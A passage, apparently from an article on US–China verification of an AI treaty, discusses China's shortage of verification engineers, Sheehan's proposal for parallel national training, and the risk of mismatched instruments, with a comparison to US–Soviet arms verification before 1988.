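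China would have to build up its own expertise for this to succeed, since the Berkeley workshop found almost nobody in China working on treaty verification. The November paper had two Chinese co-authors, Lu and Wang, which shows that interest is growing, but both are scholars of international relations, and a verification programme also needs people who can design a network tap or find the flaw in one. Sheehan's parallel approach would let each country train such people without waiting for the other. But if their engineers never worked together, the two governments could begin negotiations with different instruments and different readings, as the United States and the Soviet Union did before 1988, and would need a joint experiment to find out why the readings differed.
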